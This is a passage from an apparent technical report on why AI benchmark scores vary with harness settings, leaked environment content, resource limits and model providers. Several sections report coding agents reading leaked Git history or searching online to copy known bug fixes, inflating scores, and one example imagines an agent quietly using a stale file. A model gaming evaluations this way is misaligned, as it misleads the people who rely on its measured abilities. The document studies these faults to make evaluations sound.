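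These settings often make little difference to scores on simple tests. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) varied the sampling settings in eight combinations of model and benchmark and found no significant change in accuracy. Changing the reasoning budget made a difference in one of the eight, where scores varied by up to 2.2 points. Agents can be more sensitive. The score of the coding agent described earlier fell 11 points when Bjarnason and colleagues changed its temperature from 1.0 to 0.

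The choice of interface can affect scores even more than any one parameter. Many harnesses call every model through the request format that OpenAI introduced for chat, because most providers support it. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reports a 23-percentage-point difference on τ-bench between that format and its own interface. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. If both figures hold, using the common format for every model lowers the score of MiniMax's model far more than that of OpenAI's, even though the harness runs the same code for both.

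### Retries that help one model

A retry rule determines what the harness does when a request fails. In its comparison of providers, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times, then marked the question wrong if they still failed. Providers that often refused requests because of rate limits therefore scored lower, even though they were serving the same model. Epoch AI chose this rule to show the effect of the provider. For its public leaderboard, it normally resolves all errors before reporting a score.

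Three retries are enough when failures are independent, because a request that fails 5% of the time will fail four times in a row only about once in 160,000 requests. But a rate limit can last for minutes, so immediate retries are likely to fail too. Retries don't help with a permanent refusal. Potash found that Moonshot's service rejected three of 1,024 encyclopedia paragraphs, on political subjects such as a detained Hong Kong activist, and that Z.ai's rejected one of the same three. A prompt containing all 1,024 paragraphs would fail every time with either provider, however well the model can play the game.

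A retry rule can also raise a score by giving a model extra attempts. Suppose a model solves 50% of tasks, gets 30% wrong and ends the other 20% with a malformed answer. If the harness repeats the malformed episodes once and the model solves half of them, its score rises to 60%. Another model that solves 50% and never gives a malformed answer gets no extra attempts and stays at 50%. If the operators meant malformed answers to count as failures, this 10-point gap is false. The rule should therefore treat connection faults differently from bad replies from the model. Otterson's corrected harness never retries a reply that reached the output cap, because a second attempt would cost more money and probably hit the cap again.

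### A flag that turns on another flag

Users can change a setting without knowing that it exists. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) describes a case in lm_eval, a widely used evaluation harness. Many users apply a chat template, which marks who wrote each part of a conversation. In version 0.4.12, applying the template also turns on the flag `fewshot_as_multiturn`, which moves the worked examples from the message containing the question into separate conversation turns.

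Singh measured the effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 200 school mathematics problems. The model scored 57.5% with the examples in the same message and 51.5% with them in separate turns. With separate turns, it missed 30 problems that it had solved in the other layout and solved 18 that it had missed. If the layout made no difference on average, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 11% of the time, so the 6-point loss is uncertain. But the layout did affect individual answers: it changed whether the model was right on 24% of the problems, not far below the average of 28.7% when Singh replaced the model with compressed versions of it.

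Putting the examples in separate turns helped Llama-3.2-3B in Li and Ni's study, described earlier. The two studies used different questions, so their figures can't be combined to estimate the false gap between Llama and Qwen. But if this layout helps some models and hurts others, using it by default could raise one model's score and lower the other's. The default also affects comparisons between a chat model and a base model, which hasn't been trained on conversations. An evaluator who applies the template only to the chat model will give the two models their examples in different layouts.

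Turning the template off is also risky, because it can raise some scores and lower others. When Singh did so, the same model's mathematics score fell from 57.5% to 47.5%, but its score on 400 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark rose from 41.5% to 46.0%. These results come from one small model, and Singh presents them as exploratory.

### What public bug reports show

The best evidence on how often harnesses cause problems comes from their public issue trackers, where users report bugs, request features and ask for help. In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 19,638 issues from 57 evaluation harnesses and classified the 16,560 that concerned running an evaluation. Two researchers labelled a sample of 377 issues by hand, and a language model labelled the rest after its labels closely matched theirs on the sample.

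Of the classified issues, 41.4% arose at the stage where a user specifies the models, data and judges. Nearly half of the issues with preparing models involved problems connecting to remote services, such as failed logins, changed addresses and rate limits. Zhao and colleagues attributed 17.2% of all classified issues to missing or weak validation, which lets a harness accept invalid inputs or settings. They attributed another 6.95%, or about 1,150 issues, to configuration errors, in which a value was missing, had an unsuitable default or never reached the part of the program that needed it. The most common causes were missing features, at 24.3%, and poor documentation, at 20.3%, so most of these reports do not describe wrong scores.

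A tool can accept a setting and then ignore it, so checking that the value is permitted is not enough. COMET, a tool for scoring translations, lets users choose between two mathematical functions called softmax and sparsemax. Zhao and colleagues describe a bug in which two of its model types accepted "sparsemax" as valid but failed to pass it on, so the tool used softmax without reporting an error. The program used to run a model can also change its score. Llama-2-7B scored 0.615 on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA when lm_eval ran it with one program and 0.070 with another, because the two programs split text into tokens and generated replies differently. Someone who compared two models, each run with a different program, might miss the problem and conclude that one model knew far more trivia.

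The share of reported issues caused by configuration errors is a poor guide to the share of published comparisons that contain one. Users tend to report crashes, but they have no reason to report anything when a harness ignores a flag and returns a believable score. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how often people report problems, not how serious the problems are. They found that only 8.8% of the harnesses can alert users when scores drop between runs, and they argue that without such features, some defects never reach an issue tracker.

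Published scores can also disagree when no one can tell which setting is responsible. Anthropic reported a GPQA-Diamond score of 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings, but it couldn't tell which ones mattered because evaluators often don't publish their prompts and temperatures. Gaps this large appear to be unusual, since most of the GPQA scores that developers reported for models released between 2023 and 2025 were close to Epoch AI's own results. However, GPQA-Diamond needs far fewer settings than an agent benchmark, so this agreement is only weak evidence that published agent scores are free of such errors.

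## Environments that start or end in the wrong state

Even with the right settings, a score will be wrong if the environment does not contain what the task assumes. Before an episode starts, the harness has to supply the files or database rows the task mentions, the accounts the agent will log in with, the tools it may call, and the documents that go into its prompt, such as a shop's returns policy. The harness also has to keep the solution out of the agent's reach. After the agent's last action, nothing should change the environment until the grader has read it.

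Four kinds of fault break these conditions:

| Fault | Example | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Missing content | The order a customer wants to cancel is not in the database | Too low |
| Leaked content | The corrected code is somewhere on the agent's disk | Too high |
| Content left over from an earlier episode | Another agent has already cancelled the order | Too low or too high |
| Content altered before grading | The harness overwrites the agent's database before the grader reads it | Too low or too high |

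Epoch AI considers the environment less important than the scaffold and says it usually has little effect on results unless it is broken or agents can exploit it on many tasks. The largest errors below come from such exceptions, so they don't indicate the size of the error in a typical evaluation.

### Missing content

A task that lacks something essential usually fails on every repeat. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified with 731 public tasks. Three of the tasks always failed on Amazon's cloud service because assumptions about the environment did not hold there. This lowers every model's maximum score by 0.41 points, so it can barely change a comparison. The four phone tasks mentioned earlier are similar.

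Missing tools can lower scores much more. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects problems that researchers found by reading transcripts. In some evaluations, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of failed tasks, and adding missing tools often improved performance by over 10%. Not all of this lost performance is due to faults, since a scaffold's developers may leave out a tool on purpose.

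An environment can also contain the wrong version of a file or program. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The task's image (the saved disk contents from which the harness creates a container) was built after jq's developers had fixed the bug. The agent couldn't reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq, so it inferred that a fix already existed and started looking for it instead of writing one.

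### Leaked repository history

Many coding benchmarks use real bugs that developers have since fixed. The harness gives the agent a copy of the project from just before the fix. These projects use Git, which stores every saved version of the code (a commit) in a folder named `.git`. If the harness restores the old files but leaves that folder unchanged, the fix is still on the disk. The agent can list the later commits with one command and print the fix with another, even without internet access.

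The Chinese laboratory IQuestLab released IQuest-Coder, a 40-billion-parameter model, in January 2026 and reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* credits a developer known as Xeophon with discovering that the test environment contained future commits and that the model had read solutions from them. According to a third-party review, *IQuest-Coder-V1* (2026), the laboratory had used outdated images. IQuestLab repeated the evaluation in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%.

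The laboratory's *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) gives the 76.2% figure in a table with other models. A score of 81.4% would have been the highest in the table, just above Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9%. At 76.2%, IQuest-Coder ties with Gemini 3 Pro and trails the other four proprietary models. A second run would have given a slightly different score, but if IQuest-Coder varies as much as the agents Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the 5.2-point difference is about two and a half times the typical gap between two runs.

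Other evaluators have measured the effect by running the same models with and without the later history. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) did so on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual. Its image-building code had removed future commits from Python projects, but for other languages it had removed only the link to the online repository, which left the future commits in place. After a cleanup, none of the eight models scored higher. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Qwen's drop is only six tasks and could be chance. But if the cleanup had no effect and each model's score were independently as likely to rise as to fall, the chance that none of the eight would rise would be 1 in 256.

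*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* compared the public SWE-bench Pro containers with versions that had identical working files but no future commits. Without those commits, Opus 4.6 fell from 57.45% to 50.58%, Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.66 points and GPT-5.4 lost 3.32. GPT-5.4 lost about half as many points as Opus 4.6, even though it had printed the commit containing the fix on slightly more tasks (5.33% against 4.67%). Looking up a fix doesn't raise an agent's score on a task it would have solved anyway. Opus 4.6 lost more points than printing that commit can explain, so the rest must come from other ways of reading the history or from noise.

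Jain works at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer 2.5. Cursor's stricter harness removed the later Git history and blocked internet access, except to download from approved software registries. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 at maximum effort fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. A second model read the Opus transcripts and judged that Opus had copied the known fix in 63% of its successes, or about 55% of all tasks. Since its score fell by only 14 points, Opus could evidently solve most of those tasks without copying. Jain did not measure the two routes separately, but the transcripts suggest that the internet mattered more, because Opus found the fix online in 57% of episodes and in the Git history in 9%. Blocking the internet may also have removed legitimate help, so the drop could overstate the effect of leaked answers.

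These studies disagree about Opus 4.6. Jain found a drop of less than 1 point on SWE-bench Pro after closing both routes, while *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* found 6.87 points from the history alone. Different instructions to the agent may explain this. When models in the second study had instructions to inspect the Git history, the leak raised Qwen3.6 27B's score by about 17% and Qwen3-Coder Next's by about 21%. Jain saw more attempts to find known answers when the prompt included an instruction to keep working without stopping. Subtracting a standard amount for leaked history therefore can't correct a published score.

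Deleting the history takes several steps because Git keeps old commits as long as any branch or tag leads to them. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, detaches the working copy from its branch, deletes every branch and tag, and then has Git erase the commits that nothing leads to. Grading still works because the benchmark stores the reference fix separately. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a similar approach, which removes everything after the original bug report and blocks network access.

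Cursor instead replaces the repository's history with a single commit and restores the original history for grading. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, does the same, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. During the episode, CAIS's harness keeps the original history in a hidden folder inside the same container, where an agent that searched the whole disk might find it. CAIS acknowledges that more powerful models may get around its protections.

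Copies of a benchmark that evaluators downloaded before a repair still contain the flaw. SWE-bench's maintainers removed the future commits from their images, but Cursor was still using images from before the repair. According to *Arctic-SWE*, the SWE-bench Verified images are now clean, but the SWE-bench Pro images still contain the solutions to the tasks.

### Content left over from an earlier episode

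A harness can avoid leftover state by creating a new container for each episode and deleting it afterwards. CAIS deletes its containers, images and networks with every batch of tasks, both to save disk space and to prevent contamination. Avoiding leftover state is harder when many episodes share a website or business system, because the harness has to undo every change the previous agent made.

Suppose a harness runs model A on 500 shop tasks and then model B on the same database, but the reset between them fails for 50 tasks, 30 of which A had completed. B starts those 30 with the order already in the state the customer wants. If B sees that the order is cancelled and tells the customer, the database matches the reference solution and B passes without changing anything. If B cancels a different order, it fails. These 30 tasks are worth 6 percentage points of B's score, while A's score is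 unaffected because A ran first. On the other 20 tasks, B may start with A's mistakes and have no way to undo them.

State from earlier episodes can also remain in the grader's memory. One of the defects Chen planted to test an audit method made a verdict depend on the order in which the grader scored the episodes. Restoring the database between episodes would not fix this defect.

### τ-bench overwrites the database it grades

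The grader in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, changes the database while grading it. It computes a fingerprint of the database as the agent left it, then resets the database, carries out the reference solution and computes a second fingerprint to compare with the first. It doesn't restore the agent's version of the database afterwards.

This fault does not affect the first score, because the grader takes the fingerprint of the agent's database before the reset. τ-bench's own software uses that score and doesn't read the database again, but Chen's harness scored each episode a second time after the conversation ended. By then the database held the result of the reference solution, so the grader compared the reference solution with itself. An agent that changed nothing and said goodbye passed the database check.

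Chen had already run 4,320 episodes when this problem was found. They covered four agents and 30 shop tasks, with six models playing the customer in two languages and three repeats of each combination. According to the faulty second reading, 4,194 episodes had left the database in the right state.

Chen could not reproduce the episodes by rerunning the agents, because the provider offered neither fixed model versions nor a way to repeat the random choices. But the harness had recorded every tool call, so Chen replayed the calls against a clean database and compared the result with the reference solution. After the replay, only 2,883 episodes passed the database check. The overall success rate, which also depends on whether the agent's messages contain the required strings, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction turned 1,244 successes into failures and no failures into successes.

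There is good evidence that the replay was accurate. All 33,402 tool replies matched the recorded ones character for character. The replay also gave the original database verdict for all 137 episodes that had stopped at the step limit. The fault could not have affected those episodes because they never reached the faulty code.

| Agent | Original score | Corrected score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
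| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | −33.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | −24.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | −33.1 |
| All four | 94.3% | 65.5% | −28.8 |

The agents' scores dropped by different amounts because the fault helped only when an agent had left the database in the wrong state. DeepSeek did this more often than Qwen3.7-Plus, so the fault had raised its score more. The drop also varied by task, with a median of 19.1 points and more than 40 points on nine of the 30 tasks.

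The correction changed which agent had the highest score, but neither version of the results shows a clear winner. DeepSeek's original lead over Qwen3.7-Plus was only 0.28 points, well within the margin of error. After the correction, Qwen3.7-Plus led DeepSeek by 8.8 points (95% interval 2.0 to 15.6) and Qwen3.8-Max by only 1.2 points (95% interval −3.5 to 6.0). The corrected results therefore support placing two Qwen models above DeepSeek on these 30 tasks, all run through one provider. Even 65.5% may be too high, because the grader's text check accepts a required number when it appears inside a longer one.

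Users of τ-bench had reported the grader's side effects before Chen measured their consequences. According to one bug report, the reference solution's actions appeared after the agent's own in 1,523 of 2,334 airline records in HAL, a public archive of transcripts. In 58 records, the full reference solution appeared even though the agent had not called any tools. The original verdicts may still be right, but anyone who graded these records again could credit agents with work they had not done. Chen avoided this by replaying calls from a separate log that the agent's loop had kept.

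Another user proposed a repair, but it is off by default. It restores the data but not the list of actions, and it restores nothing if the grader crashes partway through. A later version of the benchmark, τ²-bench, avoids the problem by replaying both the agent's actions and the reference solution in new environments. But replay can introduce its own errors. A tool whose output depends on the time may return a different result, and a tool that saves a change before reporting an error can leave the database in a state the agent did not produce.

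### Why the same fault helps one model more

Leaked answers raise an agent's score by the share of tasks on which it finds the answer and would otherwise have failed. Two equally capable agents can therefore get different scores if one reads a project's history before changing the code and the other opens only the files the task mentions.

Jain's results on SWE-bench Multilingual show how much this can distort a ranking. The stricter harness again closed both the Git history and most internet access:

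| Model | Standard harness | Stricter harness | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.13 |
| Opus 4.7, maximum effort | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.33 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.55 |
| Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.27 |

Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points in the standard harness but trailed it by 4.5 in the stricter one. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.7 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.6. With only 300 tasks, some of these changes may be due to chance. The GPT models that Jain tested scored 1.1 to 3.8 points lower in the stricter harness, so newer models do not always benefit more from leaks.

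Similarly, raising Opus 4.8's reasoning effort from low to maximum improved its score by 11.7 points in the standard harness but by only 7.7 in the stricter one. About a third of the apparent benefit depended on access that the stricter harness removed.

Access to a project's history is not always a fault, because, as Jain points out, some evaluations are meant to test how well an agent uses everything in a real project, including its history. But a real project's history does not contain the fix for a bug that nobody has fixed yet. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* recommends that comparisons on SWE-bench Pro either use the cleaned containers or report to what extent the agents could see the leaked fixes.

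Missing content also affects agents differently depending on their habits. Suppose a harness fails to copy a spreadsheet in 5% of tasks. Agent A searches the disk, finds an older copy and completes 40% of those tasks with it. Agent B asks where the spreadsheet is, gets no reply and stops. If the agents do equally well on everything else, A scores 2 percentage points higher overall, although an employer might prefer an agent that asks to one that uses an old file without saying so.

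## Hardware limits, timeouts and model serving

Even when the environment contains everything a task needs, an episode can fail because the machine has too little memory or the agent runs out of time. The company serving the model may also run a worse version of it than the one its developer tested.

### Guaranteed memory and the kill threshold

Evaluators usually run many containers on one machine and give each a share of the memory. Kubernetes, a widely used program that manages containers, has two settings for this, which its manual describes in *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*. The request is the amount of memory the system sets aside for the container, and Kubernetes uses it to choose a machine with enough room. The limit is the most memory the container may use. If a container exceeds its limit, the system kills it, which usually ends the episode.

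Suppose a task's author specifies 2 GB of memory. If the harness uses that figure as both the request and the limit, a container that needs 2.1 GB for one second is killed, even if the machine has 50 GB idle. With a request of 2 GB and a limit of 6 GB, the container could have used some of the idle memory and then released it.

Brief spikes of this kind are normal for coding agents. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded memory use every second during 144 episodes with Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for coding. The scaffold used a steady 185 MB or so. Running tests or installing packages raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, typically for one or two seconds. In the most extreme episode, memory peaked at 4,060 MB but averaged 264 MB. Agents tended to repeat the same test command, and some repeats left up to 502 MB of memory occupied. A container that stays under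 its memory limit on the first test run may therefore be killed on the fifth, which penalises models that test more often.

A system may not enforce its published limits. In *AOS-Bench* (2026), every container had a recorded memory limit of 8 GiB, but measured use sometimes exceeded it. Another evaluator who strictly enforced the same limit could get lower scores from the same agents.

### Changing only the resources

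Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) measured the effect of these settings. Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 had not matched the public leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, mostly unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic had set the guaranteed memory and the kill threshold to the same value, while the leaderboard's operators used a service that let containers briefly exceed their allocation.

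Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement of each task's specification to no limit. The Claude model, the scaffold and the tasks stayed the same.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as specified | 5.8% | – |
| Up to 3 times the specification | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
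| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising resources up to three times the specification prevented crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the agents whose containers had crashed were not on the way to a correct solution. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4. The episodes saved from a crash would explain less than half of that gain even if all of them had succeeded. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that work only with plenty of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites, which means the extra resources had made some tasks easier.

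One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on each other. Some models first install large data-science libraries. If the memory limit is tight, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any code for the task. Other models write the mathematics themselves using Python's standard library and stay within the limit. If the evaluators want to reward solutions that use few resources, the first group's failure is a fair result. But the limits in Terminal-Bench 2.0 came from its contributors' own resource use, and contributors sometimes guessed too low.

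Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount of hardware resources and a higher kill threshold for each task. Evaluators should choose the two so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a threshold of three times the specification met this test. With too few runs, though, almost any two settings would pass because the scores are so noisy, and a p-value of 0.40 does not rule out a real effect of 2 points.

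Anthropic also varied the memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with 10 attempts at each. Scores rose steadily with memory, but were only 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline memory than at the baseline. If scores varied between runs as much as they did for the coding agents Bjarnason and colleagues tested, this gain is about one and a half standard errors, so the size of the effect on SWE-bench is uncertain. Other Claude models also gained from extra resources on Terminal-Bench, by different amounts, but Anthropic has not rigorously tested models from other developers.

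### Time limits measure the server as well as the model

A time limit normally includes the time the agent spends waiting for the model's replies. Suppose an agent has 15 minutes for a task that needs 5 minutes of running commands and 20,000 tokens of output. If the provider generates 50 tokens per second, the agent finishes in under 12 minutes. At 25 tokens per second, the agent needs more than 18 minutes, so it fails. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found large differences in speed between providers of the same open model, and the developer's own service was not always the fastest.

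The harness can use up the agent's time too. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, a paper from Amazon, reports that slow replies and retries left agents less time to work on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Containers running on the same machine also shared its network connection, which slowed the downloads that nearly every task needs. Anthropic has seen pass rates change with the time of day, probably because its servers are busier at some hours, but has not measured the effect. Always running model A at night and model B in the afternoon could therefore create a false gap between them.

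Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks as Software* that over half of the failed episodes on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended in a timeout. The share was 68% with Claude Code and 18% with Google's Gemini CLI, although each scaffold ran different models. These figures exclude the roughly 27% of episodes that infrastructure errors spoiled, so they may not represent the whole run.

Buchanan and colleagues gave some agents up to 32 times the normal time limit. With the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex scaffold than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's basic scaffold. The longer limit closed most of that gap and cut GPT-5.4 mini's gap from 30 points to 5, so most of Codex's apparent advantage was speed. Extra time helped the smaller Qwen models less; they solved more tasks at first and then stopped improving.

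The Amazon researchers ran 13 models five times each, with and without the benchmark's time and memory limits. All used the same scaffold, apart from small adjustments to suit each family of models. The five below show how unequal the gains were:

| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
| Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 76.0% | 3.9 |
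| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.6% | 66.3% | 2.7 |
| Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 |

GPT-5.2 trailed Gemini 3 Flash by about 1 point with the limits and led by 8 without them. That swing is about two standard errors on a cautious estimate, and this pair stands out among 78 possible pairs, so chance has probably enlarged it. Most of the gains across models came from a few tasks that repeatedly timed out. The experiment removed both limits together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

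### How Terminal-Bench reset its limits

Terminal-Bench's maintainers have changed the limits twice in 2026. The release notes for version 2.1 (2026) report that eight of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 had too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. Buchanan and colleagues explain that the maintainers raised the limits that were too tight, aiming for at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader needed. That is enough for the reference solution, but an agent may solve the task in a way that needs much more.

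The Chinese developer Z.ai had already found related faults in version 2.0. In one task, the container exposed so many processor cores that it started too many compilation jobs at once and ran out of memory, so Z.ai limited the number of visible cores. Claude Code had also crashed because a system program was missing, and Z.ai installed it. With these and other environment repairs, Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code rose from 52.4% to 57.9%. A scaffold that didn't need the missing program would have gained less, so the original fault could have made Claude Code look worse than its competitors.

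For Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, the maintainers adopted Anthropic's method. They ran the tasks with far more time, processing power and memory than seemed necessary, then chose settings generous enough not to affect the final scores. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's study, ran the calibration. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), written by a contributor to the benchmark, some tasks in version 3.0 failed because the budget was too small for the work. Reviewers noticed the problem only when they looked at agents' behaviour across the whole set of tasks.

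Every task in version 4.0 has a time limit of eight hours. Terminal-Bench reports that the leading models now rarely or never reach it, and that most of the remaining errors are refusals and replies that exceed the output limit. But Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and sometimes hit both the time limit and the output limit. The maintainers had not turned on a setting that allows it 128,000 output tokens, so its score may be too low.

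A drawback of the new limits is that they no longer reward speed, because agents hardly ever reach them. Comparing versions 3.0 and 4.0 can't show how much the new limits changed scores, since the maintainers also removed eight tasks and fixed 19. They treat scores from the two versions as incomparable and require new runs after any change to the agents' resources.

### Should readers distrust gaps below 3 points?

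Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 percentage points until the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations. It bases this threshold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where scores varied by just under 2 points across the moderate resource settings and simple confidence intervals add another 1 to 2 points. The threshold is a rule of thumb, and the evidence for it comes mainly from one company's models on one benchmark.

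Three points is often too low a threshold. The Amazon results show that lifting time and memory limits can change the gap between two models by 9 points, and the scaffold comparison by Buchanan and colleagues involved 20 points. Confidence intervals on many agent benchmarks are also wider than 1 to 2 points, as the earlier figures for Terminal-Bench 2.0 show. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, so two tasks are worth 3 points. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, a copy of the leaderboard, lists Sonnet 5 at 12.4% ± 3.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash at 11.2% ± 2.4. If those errors are independent, the margin of error on the 1.2-point gap is about 3.9 points, not counting any effect of hardware.

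The threshold can be too high when tasks need few resources. Varying memory over a fivefold range changed SWE-bench scores by only 1.5 points, and a multiple-choice test doesn't run in a container that could run out of memory. If evaluators run both models many times on the same machines, with limits that neither reaches, a 2-point gap can be good evidence of a real difference between them.

### The same weights on different servers

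The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with enough hardware can serve it. Evaluators often rent access from a provider instead of running the model themselves. Epoch AI considers the provider the largest source of variation in scores for open models. In its tests, providers served the recently released GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the older Qwen3. Such poor serving can make a new model look weaker than it is.

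Some providers quantise a model, storing its numbers with fewer digits to save memory and money. This slightly changes every calculation. Others offer a shorter context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, so the scaffold must discard or compress an agent's history sooner. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* found that context windows differ even between providers that list the same model.

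Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared five programs for running open models, keeping the weights, decoding settings and hardware the same. The choice of program changed benchmark scores by up to 16.6 percentage points. They tested models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, so the largest models may behave differently. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, also compared five programs and found that the effect depended strongly on the model. Running two models with the same program therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Pape and colleagues also examined 35,000 machine-learning publications and found that researchers rarely report which program they used.

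The Chinese developer Moonshot AI began checking providers after users complained about how its Kimi K2 model called tools. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each provider 4,000 requests and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service. One measure is the share of attempted tool calls that follow the required format. The other is an agreement score (F1), which is high when the provider's copy calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's. These are some results for one version of K2 from November 2025:

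| Provider | Tool calls attempted | In the correct format | Agreement on when to call a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | – |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | At least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

Repeated runs on Moonshot's own service matched only 84% of the time on average, because the model's replies vary, so Moonshot treats anything above 80% as acceptable. By that standard, the Groq and Nebius services differed from Moonshot's. Moonshot competes with these providers and chose the test, but it has published half of the requests so that others can repeat the check. The results don't translate directly into benchmark scores, since some scaffolds let an agent correct a malformed call.

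vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces one such failure mainly to K2's chat template. vLLM is a free program for serving models. When a developer ran K2 on it and sent Moonshot's 4,000 requests, only 218 replies contained a valid tool call, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service. There were three faults:

- vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the text instead of calling a tool. The template had not declared the relevant setting in the way vLLM required, and vLLM dropped it without an error.
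- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template copied the list's raw code into the prompt.
- vLLM discarded usable tool calls if their identifiers lacked an expected prefix.

After repairs to the template, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007. An evaluator who tested K2 before the repairs might have concluded that it was bad at using tools.

Another 318 calls were still invalid, some because the model called a tool that was not in the request. Moonshot's own service prevents this by restricting which tokens the model can produce, but vLLM had no such restriction. Six of the 16 entries in Moonshot's table, including vLLM and Together, have 72% to 76% of their calls in the correct format. A missing restriction probably explains more of these results than damaged weights do. Moonshot's published scores therefore reflect both the model and the software serving it.

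Moonshot AI found that many odd benchmark scores came from users choosing the wrong decoding settings. Its service now enforces the correct settings when the model reasons. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which Moonshot released with Kimi K2.6, describes a broader set of six checks. One is a five-minute image-reading test that catches faults in how the provider handles images. Another uses competition mathematics problems to make the model write long answers, which reveal damage from quantisation and memory faults that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each.

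Testing a provider from outside can show that its replies differ from those of a reference copy of the model, but not why. *DiFR* (2025) compared four providers of the small model Llama 3.1 8B with a copy running at standard precision. Groq's replies were close to the reference, while those from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Heavy quantisation could cause such a difference, but so could a harmless change to the chat template.

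### Faults on a developer's own servers

Using the developer's own service avoids only some of these problems. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that degraded Claude's replies in August and September 2025. The first fault sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a much longer context window, which gave worse replies. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Later requests in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server, so an agent could have received poor replies for most of an episode.

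The second fault occasionally inserted unlikely tokens, such as Thai characters in an English reply or obvious syntax errors in code. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for four days and Sonnet 4 for nine days. The third fault, a bug in the software that prepares the model for Google's chips, sometimes dropped the most probable next token. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Haiku 3.5.

The faults affected some services more than others. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The other two faults affected neither service. Two evaluators who tested Sonnet 4 on the same afternoon through different services could therefore have received replies of different quality. Anthropic has not published the faults' effect on any benchmark score.

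Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because they were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic investigated because users complained. It has since developed tests that better separate working servers from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the servers its customers use.

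## Errors in grading, logging and re-grading

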